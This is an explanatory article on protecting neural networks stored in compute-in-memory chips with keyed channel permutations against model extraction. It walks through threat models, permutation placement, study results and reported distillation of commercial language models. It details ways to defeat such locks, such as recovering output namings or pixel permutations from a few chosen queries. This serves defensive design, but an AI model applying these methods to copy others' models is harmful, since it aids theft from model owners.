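# Keyed permutation of neural network channels as a defence against copying a model through its queries

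## Background: copying a model by asking it questions, and what a secret permutation changes

A keyed permutation of channels locks a trained neural network by storing part of it in a scrambled order determined by a secret key. A device needs the key to send each signal to the correct weights; otherwise, the network produces wrong answers. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020) proposed the idea in *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* for chips that compute inside their own memory, as one half of a scheme they named DualSecure. They wanted to stop someone who never looks inside the network from training a copy on its answers.

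### Training a copy on recorded answers

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training sets them. A program runs labelled examples through the network, such as photographs with the name of the object in each, and nudges the weights until the outputs match the labels. Labels are expensive, because people usually have to write them. Model extraction avoids most of that expense by using somebody else's finished network as the labeller:

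1. The attacker collects inputs that have no labels, for instance pictures from a public collection.
2. The attacker feeds each input to the target model.
3. The attacker stores each answer beside its input. One such record is an input-output pair.
4. The attacker trains a new network, the surrogate model, on the pairs.

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) describes six attacks on language models that follow the same steps, using the model's text replies as training data.

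Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, write the training step as a minimisation. In slightly plainer notation it is

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(g_{\theta}(x_i),\,f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the target model, $x_i$ is the $i$-th query, $f(x_i)$ is the recorded answer, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The surrogate is $g_\theta$, where $\theta$ is all its weights. The loss $L$ grows as the surrogate's output moves away from the recorded answer, and "arg min" selects the weights $\theta^{*}$ that make the average loss smallest. The true labels do not appear in the formula, so the surrogate is trained to match whatever $f$ returns, right or wrong, and the whole defence depends on this.

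The quality of the copy depends on what the target model returns and what queries the attacker can send. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, studied 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. Some targets return only a label ("cat"), some return a probability for every class, and a few add an explanation that highlights the influential parts of the image. The attackers' queries range from images similar to the training data to images a program generates from scratch.

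Oliynyk and colleagues also distinguish two measures that are important for a locked model. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the true label, and *fidelity* is the share on which it agrees with the target. The two are close when the target is nearly always right, but if the target is usually wrong, a surrogate can have high fidelity and still be useless because its accuracy is low.

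### What copies now achieve

Experiments by Xu and colleagues give a fair idea of how accurate copies currently are. They attacked image classifiers that carried four existing kinds of watermark, a hidden mark meant to reappear in any copy. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes of small pictures, the originals scored 90 to 91%. Surrogates trained on the class probabilities for pictures from a different public collection scored 85 to 89%, and those trained on labels alone scored 80 to 83%. On a harder test with 200 bird species, the originals scored about 82%, surrogates trained on probabilities about 74%, and label-only surrogates about 51%. The surrogates had the same architecture (the arrangement and sizes of the layers) as their targets, which helps the attacker, but none of them needed the original training data.

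The threat extends well beyond small image classifiers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that replicated performance similar to that of the language model GPT-3.5 with minimal resources, and others that reconstructed object-detection and path-planning models for self-driving cars from queries alone.

All of these copies behave like the original, but recovering its weights is a different and much harder goal. Zhao and colleagues report that one to four queries per weight are enough for a simple model such as logistic regression, because each answer gives the attacker an equation to solve. The weights of a deep network are harder to recover this way. The strictest goal short of identical weights is for the copy to return the same raw output as the target for every possible input, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026)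 call functionally equivalent extraction in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*.

Progress on copying models through queries has been quick, though on small networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, rebuilt networks from their output labels alone. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The networks had four or six inner layers of just 16 neurons (units that each compute one output value). Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to know the architecture of a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, because the same queries reveal it, and they recovered it exactly for every model they tested.

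A surrogate can match a model's answers without having the same weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that many different sets of weights give the same function. For example, reordering the neurons of an inner layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, does not change the output. This hardly matters to a thief who wants a working product, because a surrogate that behaves like the original is enough.

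### Layers, channels and the crossbar

A network processes its input one layer at a time. The main work of a layer is a weighted sum. From inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ it computes outputs

$$y_j=\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i\,w_{i,j}$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the weight that connects input $i$ to output $j$. A simple nonlinear step usually follows, such as replacing negative values with zero, and the results become the inputs of the next layer.

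In an image network, the inputs and outputs are whole maps, called channels. A colour photograph enters as three channels: red, green and blue. Each filter in a convolutional layer slides a small window over all the incoming channels and produces one new channel, which may respond to edges or a texture, for example. Each filter has separate weights for each incoming channel, so the weights for the red channel are wrong for the green one. The same is true of the hundreds of unnamed channels deeper in the network. Zou, Du and Kvatinsky (2022) explain in *Review of Security Techniques for Memristor Computing Systems* that the filters can be rearranged into a matrix, so the formula above covers this case too.

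An ordinary processor spends much of its time and energy on fetching weights from memory. A compute-in-memory chip leaves them where they are. It stores the weights in a crossbar, a grid of memory cells with wires along the rows and columns, and lets the physics of the circuit do the arithmetic. Each cell has a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it, and that conductance represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to voltage times conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that meet on a column wire add up. Three rows and two columns are enough to see it, with voltages in volts (V), conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamperes (µA):

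| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 10 µS → 1 µA | 40 µS → 4 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 20 µS → 4 µA | 10 µS → 2 µA |
| Row 3, at 0.3 V | 30 µS → 9 µA | 20 µS → 6 µA |
| Current leaving the column | 14 µA | 12 µA |

If A stood for "cat" and B for "ship", the answer would be "cat". All six multiplications and all the additions happen at once. Real chips need converters to turn digital numbers into voltages and currents back into digital numbers. They also need a way to represent negative weights, since conductance can't be negative. Zou and colleagues describe two: shifting all the weights upwards, or representing each weight as the difference between two cells.

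### Why the weights stay, and why encryption fits badly

Many of these chips use memristors as cells. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, define a memristor as a device whose resistance depends on the history of the voltage and current through it. In non-volatile memristors, that resistance is a state of the material that persists when the power is off. Huang and colleagues say this suits battery-powered devices because the chip leaks no power while idle and doesn't need to reload the network when it starts.

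A thief who picks up the chip can also switch it on and start asking it questions. A company that sells answers over the internet can count queries and cut off a suspicious customer, but Huang and colleagues note that nobody can easily count the queries to a chip in someone else's hands. They also consider reading the weights out with fine probes, but few people have the skills and equipment for that. Recording the chip's answers and training a surrogate on them takes only patience and computing power.

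Stolen weights are hard to move to another analogue chip. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), cells differ between devices and programming is imperfect, so a network must be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the hardware that will run it. A surrogate avoids this problem because its owner can train it for any hardware.

Encrypting the stored weights to protect them would make the array's results wrong, because it computes directly with the values in its cells. Huang and colleagues explain that a chip with encrypted cells would have to read them row by row, decrypt them at the edge of the array, and do the sums in digital logic. It would then lose the benefit of computing inside the array. The alternative is to keep encrypted weights elsewhere and decrypt them before writing them into the crossbar. Zou and colleagues object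 that this needs extra write operations and leaves the weights exposed while the array works. Ulmann and colleagues count writing among the main practical burdens of these cells, because it takes energy and time and wears them out.

*In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss* (2025) reports an encryption design that cuts delay by 95% on average compared with AES, the standard cipher, in simulations of seven networks. However, the encrypted memory only stores the weights. A separate array does the multiplying, and it receives the weights unencrypted.

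### A permutation, its matrix and its key

Scrambling the order of the conductances avoids this difficulty because they are still ordinary conductances, so the array can still multiply and add with them. Only the inputs need rearranging.

A permutation is a reordering in which every item appears exactly once. One can write it as a matrix $P$ of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. For three items, one such matrix is

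$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\begin{pmatrix}v_1\\v_2\\v_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}v_3\\v_1\\v_2\end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse $P^{-1}$ restores the original order. For a permutation matrix, the inverse is the transpose $P^{T}$, which is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. So $P^{T}P$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged.

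Now let $G$ be the table of conductances in the example and $v$ the list of voltages, so that the column currents are $G^{T}v$. The owner stores $PG$ instead of $G$: the old third row comes first, then the old first row, then the old second. A user with the key rearranges the voltages in the same way, and the two reorderings cancel:

$$(PG)^{T}(Pv)=G^{T}P^{T}P\,v=G^{T}v$$

The columns again deliver 14 and 12 µA, and the answer is "cat". A user without the key applies the voltages in their old order and gets $G^{T}P^{T}v$, which comes to 11 and 13 µA, so the answer is now "ship". The stored weights and the multiplications are all correct, but the voltages are paired with the wrong weights.

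The key is a secret number that selects $P$ from all the possible channel orders. Three channels have $3\times2\times1=6$ possible orders, and $n$ channels have $n!$, which grows very fast. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) describes a circuit in which the key determines which row each input drives, so the first input might drive row 5, row 1000 or its original row. When the inputs are the previous layer's output channels, this rearrangement is a channel shuffle.

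The lock works only because the owner reorders just one side. If the owner also reordered the previous layer's outputs to match, the function would be unchanged, as Biswas and colleagues observe of inner neurons, and anybody could run the model. The secret is therefore how the two orders match, since neither order means anything by itself.

The claim behind the defence is that the model's answers are wrong without the key, which makes the query-answer pairs an attacker records worthless as training data.

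The attacker's $f$ in the training formula is now the locked model, so minimising the loss yields a faithful copy of its mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested the claim about wrong answers by running a network with random keys and measuring its accuracy. They did not train a surrogate on the results, so "worthless" is a somewhat bold inference. A lock that always swapped "cat" and "ship" would also give wrong answers, but an attacker could undo it with a few pictures. For the lock to work, its errors must be hard to turn back into right answers. The lock also does not stop a key holder from copying the model, because the answers they receive are correct and as useful for training as before.

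Under Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, security must rest on the key and not on a hidden design, so the defence has to hold even when the attacker knows how it works. A designer should assume that the attacker has read the circuit diagram, knows which layer the owner shuffled and how many channels it has, and lacks only the order of the channels. Designs leak through publications, former employees and opened chips, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that even an undisclosed architecture may not stay secret from someone with enough correct answers. An owner can replace a leaked key by rewriting the affected weights in a new order, but replacing a leaked design requires making new chips.

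## Deciding which attackers the key must stop

All the attackers below know how the defence works, but they differ in what else they have, such as a device, a key, a recording or a copy of the stored weights. A keyed permutation stops only some of them, so a designer should decide which ones matter before choosing a layer to shuffle. The test for each attacker is whether the permutation keeps them from getting correct labels, the right answers that make input-output pairs worth training on.

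| Attacker | What they have | Does the permutation deny correct labels? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder or thief | A device, but no key | Yes, if the device forgets its key at power-off and can't get it back unaided | Signals reach the wrong weights, so the answers are wrong |
| Paying customer | A device and a valid key | No | The customer paid for correct answers |
| Eavesdropper | A recording of permuted inputs and the answers to them | Only partly | The answers are right, and only the order of the inputs is secret |
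| Laboratory | The stored weights, in scrambled order | At first | The weights fail in the wrong order, but the laboratory can look for the right order or retrain the model |
| Insider | A key to leak, perhaps without a device | No, once the key reaches someone with a matching device | The leaked key makes a thief as capable as a customer |

### The thief, and the state of the device

The scheme is best suited to stopping a thief who has stolen the device. *Thwarting Replication Attack against Memristor-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a captured drone that navigates with a memristor chip. Whoever captures it can feed in any images and record the outputs. In a test on handwritten digits, surrogate models trained on 900 of these image-output pairs approached 90% accuracy, about the same as a model trained on the true labels. This held even when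 the surrogate was a different type of model from the original. The task is easy and the models were simple, so this result can't be used to estimate how many queries it would take to copy a large network. Still, a device that answers ten queries a second would produce 900 outputs in 90 seconds, so even brief access to an unlocked device is dangerous.

Whether the key stops someone who steals the device depends largely on what the device needs before it will work. Huang and colleagues keep the key on a server. The chip downloads it after authentication (a check that the user or the chip is genuine) and holds it in SRAM, a memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. This protects a device that was off when the thief took it, but a drone captured while running still has its key. If the chip can authenticate itself without the user, a stolen chip with a network connection would also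 pass the check and download the key, until the owner told the server to refuse it.

Keys generated on the device have the same weakness. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) derives its key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns manufacturing variation into a secret specific to one device. Its digit classifier scored 96.74% with the key and below 15% without it. The lower score applies to an attacker who has copied the weights but can't use the PUF. The original device regenerates its key whenever it runs, so someone who steals the device gets correct answers unless it also requires the user to authenticate.

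### The eavesdropper gets correct answers to scrambled inputs

Suppose the owner permutes inputs before they travel to the chip. In the three-row crossbar described earlier, voltages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 V reach the rows as 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 V, and the answer is still "cat". Somebody recording the row wires and the answer therefore has a correct label beside a scrambled input. Over many queries $x$, the recording consists of pairs $(Px, f(x))$, and a surrogate $g$ trained on them learns

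$$g(z)\approx f(P^{-1}z)$$

The surrogate works for anyone who scrambles its inputs with the same $P$ and fails on ordinary inputs.

Rajendran and colleagues prove a more general relation for networks whose weights and signals are all $+1$ or $-1$. For a layer with weights $W$, thresholds $B$ and input $X$, they show that

$$\psi_R\big(\operatorname{sign}(W^{*\top}\beta_R(X)-B^{*})\big)=\operatorname{sign}(W^{\top}X-B)$$

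Here $R$ is the key, $W^{*}$ and $B^{*}$ are the stored, transformed values, $\beta_R$ transforms the input and $\psi_R$ restores the output. The equation guarantees that the key holder loses no accuracy. It also means that signals recorded between $\beta_R$ and $\psi_R$ follow one fixed function, which a surrogate can learn even if its inputs look scrambled.

The attacker still has to find the channel order, but three colour channels have only six possible orders. An eavesdropper who knows the original inputs, perhaps because their own camera films the same scene, can pair those with the recorded answers. A shuffle between inner layers gives even less protection here, because the inputs and final answers travel outside the chip in their ordinary order. The remedy is to encrypt the connection, as Yang and colleagues do for the training data their base station sends to the drone. The key download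 needs encrypting as well.

### The laboratory and the insider

Reading the weights out of a chip is hard, though perhaps less hard than the density of the cells suggests. Huang and colleagues point out that the owner uses converters at the edge of the array to check each cell's conductance while programming it, so the converters' digital output reveals the weights without anyone touching a cell. Zou and colleagues add that commercial memristor boards have standard connectors and ports, which an attacker might also exploit to read the weights.

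The laboratory gets the correct value of every weight in the shuffled layer, but in the wrong order. Rahman and Burleson designed their permutation circuit with this attacker in mind. The weights are useless as they stand, but the laboratory can now run the model in software, where it can test possible orders quickly and retrain the scrambled network on a small labelled set. Designers need to measure how long the permutation resists these attacks. Rajendran and colleagues also assume that their PUF's output always stays hidden. A designer should examine that kind of assumption closely, because equipment that can read a converter might also read a key held in nearby SRAM while the chip is running.

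An insider needs no equipment to leak the key. The key contains no part of the model, so it is useless until it reaches someone with a device whose weights are in the matching order. Rahman and Burleson recommend updating keys periodically. This limits the damage on devices the owner can still reach, but a stolen device kept offline keeps its old order, so the leaked key will always work on it. An update also doesn't affect input-output pairs that somebody has already recorded.

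### Metered services and sold devices

Huang and colleagues treat the *unauthorised* user as the adversary, based on a comparison between chips and online services. Online providers often charge per query, which, according to Zhao and colleagues, lets them monitor queries, alter outputs and limit access. Such a provider has to suspect its own customers, because any paid query may be part of a theft. The buyer of a chip pays once for the hardware and the model together, and afterwards nobody can easily count the queries. Huang and colleagues therefore consider the buyer entitled to use the model, and design the lock to stop everyone else.

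Holding the key is a reasonable sign that a customer has paid, but a paying customer can also copy the model. Nobody counts the queries this customer makes to the chip, so copying is easier than it would be through an online service. The customer can collect as many correct input-output pairs as the chip has time to produce, whichever layer is permuted and however long the key is. The owner can fall back on a contract, or on defences that alter the answers customers receive.

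### Copying by people with working access

Some customers go to great lengths to copy language models, even when the provider is watching. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is usually called *distillation*, and developers routinely do it with their own models. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that hid where requests came from, and premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers.

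The agencies call this access unauthorised because it broke the providers' terms of use, but the accounts worked and received model outputs. With a keyed chip, the equivalent would be using a valid key outside the licence, which a permutation can't distinguish from honest use.

An online provider can examine its traffic, whereas the seller of a chip would see none. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the companies. A single prompt could look harmless, but the campaigns became visible when variations of a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's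 release. Detection hasn't ended the problem. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

People disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from copying. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as unfounded and credited the country's own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official says industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people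 familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Some researchers estimate a smaller effect. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that copied answers help mainly in an early stage of training, when a model learns from examples of good replies, and that much work remains after it. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) makes the stronger claim that losing access would not massively hamper the Chinese laboratories. The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3, given the timing. As SCSP acknowledges, benchmark scores can't settle the matter because they don't separate a developer's own progress from gains through distillation.

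The dispute matters less to a chip designer, because it concerns how far copied answers can take a developer who is building a very large general model. Even the sceptics accept that copied answers help. A chip that classifies images has a much narrower job. Surrogates of small image classifiers already come within a few percentage points of the original on easy tests, so correct answers may be almost the only thing a thief lacks.

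### What a recovered key adds

Much of the research on breaking hardware keys assumes an oracle, a correctly unlocked copy that the attacker can query while searching for the key. The assumption comes from logic locking, in which a designer adds key-controlled parts to a digital circuit so that, for example, the factory can't sell extra working chips. *Hide & Seek* (2022) describes the standard case, in which the attacker has the complete locked circuit and can query one working chip. They want the key so they can pirate the design or produce extra chips.

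Somebody copying a neural network may not need the key at all. An oracle returns a correct label for every query, so its owner can start collecting pairs immediately. Finding the key brings them three further things:

- They can keep using the device after the owner withdraws authorisation or the power fails.
- They can unlock other devices whose weights are in the same order.
- If they can also read the stored weights, they can put them back in order and have the original model instead of an approximation.

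Recovering the original model can be worth the effort, since label-only surrogates performed far worse than the original on the bird-species test by Xu and colleagues. But the recovered weights may still perform worse on another analogue chip. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model to the electrical characteristics of its own chip, where it scored about 91%, but the same weights scored roughly 40 to 70% on other chips.

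Key recovery matters more to an attacker who has only brief access to an unlocked device. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2021) notes that some attacks assume just a few correct input-output patterns, such as those used to test chips. A few dozen correct answers would train a poor surrogate, but they could help the attacker recognise a good guess at the key. An attacker who also had a locked device could then use that key on it to generate as many correct pairs as they wanted. Resistance to oracle-guided key search is most valuable against this kind of attacker.

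Whether an attacker can get an oracle depends largely on the product. The same survey associates oracles with high-volume production, and their absence with low-volume, security-critical work. *UNSAIL* (2020) adds that attackers must obtain the unlocked chip on the open market, some time after manufacture. The designer of a consumer gadget should assume that attackers will buy one on the first day of sale. The lock then protects mainly lost, stolen and unsold units. Few people ever possess a working military drone, and preventing whoever captures one from getting correct answers may alone justify the lock.

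### Questions to answer before going on

1. Who will hold a working device, and would it matter if one of them copied the model? If it would, the permutation can't be the only defence.
2. What must happen after a power cut before the device gives correct answers again? If it needs nothing from a person or a server, a thief can use it as a customer would.
3. How many correct answers does a useful surrogate need, and how quickly can one device produce them? The owner can find out by training one.
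4. Where can an outsider record inputs or answers, and does encryption cover those connections?
5. Could someone who reads the weights also read the key while the chip is running?
6. How many devices would one leaked key unlock, and can the owner still reach them to change it?

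## Choosing what to permute: inputs, inner channels or outputs

An owner can place a keyed permutation at a model's input, at its output or between two of its layers. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but the placement changes what kind of wrong answers people without the key get, and some kinds are still good data for training a copy.

### Reordering both sides of a sum

As the crossbar example showed, a weighted sum doesn't change when the owner reorders the weights and the key holder reorders the inputs in the same way. For instance, the inputs (2, 5, 1) and the weights (1, 0, 3) give $2\times1+5\times0+1\times3=5$. If the owner stores the weights as (3, 1, 0), a key holder reorders the inputs to (1, 2, 5) and still gets $1\times3+2\times1+5\times0=5$. Someone without the key leaves the inputs in their original order and gets $2\times3+5\times1+1\times0=11$.

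The identity $(PW)^{T}(Px)=W^{T}x$ holds for any weight matrix $W$, input $x$ and permutation matrix $P$, so an owner can lock a finished model without retraining it or reducing accuracy for the key holder. The identity also holds for a convolutional layer if $P$ moves whole channels. A nonlinear step $\sigma$ that acts on each value separately needs no change, because $\sigma(Px)=P\sigma(x)$.

The identity does have a condition: every path that carries the permuted signal must end at weights in the matching order.

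We can compare the three positions by writing the model as $f(x)=g(h(x))$, where $h$ is everything before an inner permutation and $g$ is everything after it. $Q$ is a permutation of the outputs.

| What the owner permutes | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | $Q^{-1}Qf(x)=f(x)$ | $Qf(x)$: the right answer under the wrong name |
| Inputs | $f(P^{-1}Px)=f(x)$ | $f(P^{-1}x)$: the right model, applied to a scrambled input |
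| Inner channels | $g(P^{-1}Ph(x))=f(x)$ | $g(P^{-1}h(x))$: correct early layers, then mismatched weights |

### Outputs: a change of names

If the owner permutes only the outputs, the score for "cat" might always appear as the score for "ship". A surrogate trained on these answers learns to separate cats from ships just as well as it would from correct labels.

The attacker then shows it one known picture from each class and notes the name it returns. Ten classes can be named in 3,628,800 ways, but nine pictures are enough to find the right naming, since the tenth name follows by elimination. The model will sometimes misclassify a picture, so a careful attacker would use a few per class, which is still a tiny fraction of the labelling the owner paid for.

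Low accuracy without the key is therefore weak evidence that a lock works. A more informative number is the accuracy after the best renaming:

$$A^{*}=\sum_{k}\max_{c}\Pr(\text{true class}=c,\ \text{answer}=k)$$

For each answer $k$, the attacker substitutes the most common true class $c$ among the inputs that receive it. Consider two locked models with ten equally common classes. One would be 90% accurate if its class names had not been cyclically shifted, so its raw accuracy is at most 10%, but its $A^{*}$ is at least 90%. The other answers "ship" for every input, so its accuracy and $A^{*}$ are both 10%. Only the second model's labels are useless to an attacker. If a model returns a score for every class, the attacker can fit a more flexible correction than a renaming, so $A^{*}$ is a minimum estimate of what they can recover.

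### Inputs: a working model of scrambled pictures

Permuting the inputs makes the model give wrong answers to ordinary pictures. However, the defence is vulnerable at the connection that carries the permuted signal, where the eavesdropper described in the previous section can record permuted inputs with their correct answers. How well a surrogate trained on these recordings can perform depends on its architecture.

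A fully connected network, in which every input has its own weight to every neuron of the first layer, loses nothing. One training step changes the first layer's weights by

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,x\,\delta^{T}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the error signal from the rest of the network. Now replace $x$ with $Px$ and start from $PW_0$ instead of $W_0$. By the identity, the layer's output is unchanged, so $\delta$ is unchanged too, and the step becomes $P(x\delta^{T})$. The weights after every step are the old ones in a new order. Training starts from random weights, for which one order is as likely as another, so the attacker can expect the same accuracy from scrambled inputs as from ordinary ones.

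Permuting all the input pixels disrupts the spatial structure that a convolutional network relies on. Its filters use the same few weights at every position in the picture, which works because neighbouring pixels are related and an edge looks much the same wherever it occurs. After the permutation, a three-by-three window contains nine values from unrelated places, and the set of places is different at each position.

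Permuting the input pixels reduces accuracy only slightly on simple pictures. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, used a secret key to permute all 784 pixels of small greyscale images and trained convolutional networks on the result. They wanted to protect classifiers against inputs subtly altered to fool them. The error rate rose from 1% to between 1.4 and 3% on handwritten digits, depending on the network, and from about 8% to a little over 11% on pictures of clothing.

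Taran and colleagues warn that an attacker who can see the permuted signal can easily discover the key. If the attacker can also choose the inputs, two pictures are enough to recover a permutation of 784 pixels. With 256 grey levels, two pictures can give each pixel a unique pair of values, and the attacker can see where each pair ends up. Even the scrambled pictures alone may reveal too much. *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* (2024) notes that two early schemes for training on encrypted images were not robust enough against attackers who had only the encrypted images.

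### Pixel shuffling in blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, turned input permutation into a lock for stolen models. They limited the damage to convolution by shuffling pixels only within small blocks:

1. Divide the picture into square blocks, $M$ pixels on a side.
2. Write out each block as a list of $3M^2$ values, one for each colour of each pixel.
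3. Reorder every list with the same keyed permutation.
4. Put the blocks back in place and train the network on the shuffled pictures.

No weights in a convolutional layer can exactly cancel this shuffle, because the shuffle moves values between pixels. The network therefore has to learn from shuffled pictures from the start.

*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) reports larger tests by the same two researchers, with the first author's names in the other order. They also tried inverting and encrypting pixel values, but the accuracies below, in per cent, are for the shuffle alone. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

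| Block side | CIFAR-10: right key | Wrong key | No shuffle | ImageNet: right key | Wrong key | No shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 94.76 | 36.36 | 31.43 | 73.00 | 46.57 | 40.35 |
| 4 pixels | 92.58 | 20.23 | 27.77 | 72.41 | 13.06 | 32.98 |
| 8 pixels | 86.40 | 17.00 | 14.42 | 70.85 | 1.25 | 11.74 |
| 16 pixels | 77.24 | 10.57 | 13.36 | 67.03 | 0.23 | 4.22 |
| Unprotected model | 95.45 | – | – | 73.70 | – | – |

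The right-key columns show how much accuracy the networks lose when shuffling disrupts locality. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide, so each 16-pixel block covers a quarter of it, and shuffling within these blocks lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points. ImageNet pictures are much larger, and the same block size lowers accuracy by less than seven points. These columns also suggest how well an eavesdropper's surrogate could do, because the protected networks were also trained on shuffled pictures, although they had the true labels for the full training set.

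The other columns show why small blocks give poor protection. With two-pixel blocks, someone who ignores the shuffle still gets the right answer for 40% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.1% by guessing. Labels that accurate are still useful. The owner therefore has to choose between weak protection and a less accurate model.

Both studies tested fine-tuning attacks, in which an attacker who has the stored weights retrains the model on a small labelled set. In the 2020 tests, the attacker chose a forged key and retrained the model to work with it. Accuracy reached 40 to 46% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and AprilPyone and Kiya judged the method robust. MaungMaung and Kiya later gave the attacker 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, and accuracy reached 86.31% with four-pixel blocks.

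Using a forged key had made the 2020 attack harder than necessary. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2021) retested two-pixel blocks with an attacker who tried to remove the key instead. With 1,000 images, the model reached 78.01% accuracy, compared with 46.45% in the 2020 test. This is probably because a network trained on lightly shuffled images already handles ordinary ones fairly well, whereas with a forged key it has to learn a second artificial order.

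### Later models that absorb the input shuffle

Convolution causes the trade-off between accuracy and protection, and newer architectures can avoid this trade-off. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of values and multiplies every list by the same matrix, called the patch embedding. This multiplication is a fully connected layer over the pixels inside a patch, so the permutation identity applies to them exactly.

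Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022), in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, used this to lock a model after training. They reordered the rows of the patch embedding to match the pixel shuffle, and they also shuffled the patches and reordered the values that encode each patch's position. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 99.03% both before locking and afterwards with the key. On ordinary images, the locked model's accuracy was 9.06%, about the level of guessing. The owner can change the key by reordering the original weights again. *An Encryption Method of ConvMixer Models without Performance Degradation* (2022) applies the same matching to a convolutional network that begins with a patch embedding.

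*Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya, 2026) extends the method beyond classification to a model that finds and outlines objects in photographs. Without protection, the model's average precision, a score from 0 to 100, was 51.4. Permuting only the photographs reduced it to 0.035, and permuting the weights to match brought it back to 50.1. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to JPEG compression.

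That scheme is meant to hide pictures from the cloud server that runs the model. The server receives permuted pictures and produces correct results, so it has the data an eavesdropper would need to train a surrogate. Because the weights match the permuted pixels exactly, a vision transformer with the same patches could in principle copy the model without any loss from the shuffle. Even with large blocks, a designer can't count on scrambled inputs to make recorded queries and results useless for training a copy.

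Scrambling inputs may degrade surrogates more on tasks other than classification. Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, trained networks from scratch on images transformed with a fixed key, without giving them the key or any ordinary images, which is close to the eavesdropper's position. Transformations that gave similar classification accuracy gave substantially different results on two other tasks, estimating how far a picture had been rotated and putting shuffled pieces back in place. An image classifier is therefore among the easier models to copy from scrambled inputs, and a designer whose model does something else should train a surrogate for that task.

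### Inner channels: ordinary inputs and wrong answers

When the shuffle is between layers, the user supplies ordinary pictures, so there are no permuted inputs to record. Without the key, the early layers still process the pictures correctly, but the next layer's weights receive the wrong channels and the answers are wrong. Of the three positions, this is the only one where an attacker without the key can't get correct answers either by renaming the labels or by recording a key holder's permuted inputs.

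The terms "input" and "output" can mislead in the chip literature because Huang and colleagues use them in two senses. Their "input-output channel shuffle" involves the output channels of one layer and the input channels of the next, and it leaves the device's outer ports in their ordinary order. They also write about "input-output pair" attacks, where the input is the picture that enters the device and the output is the answer that leaves it.

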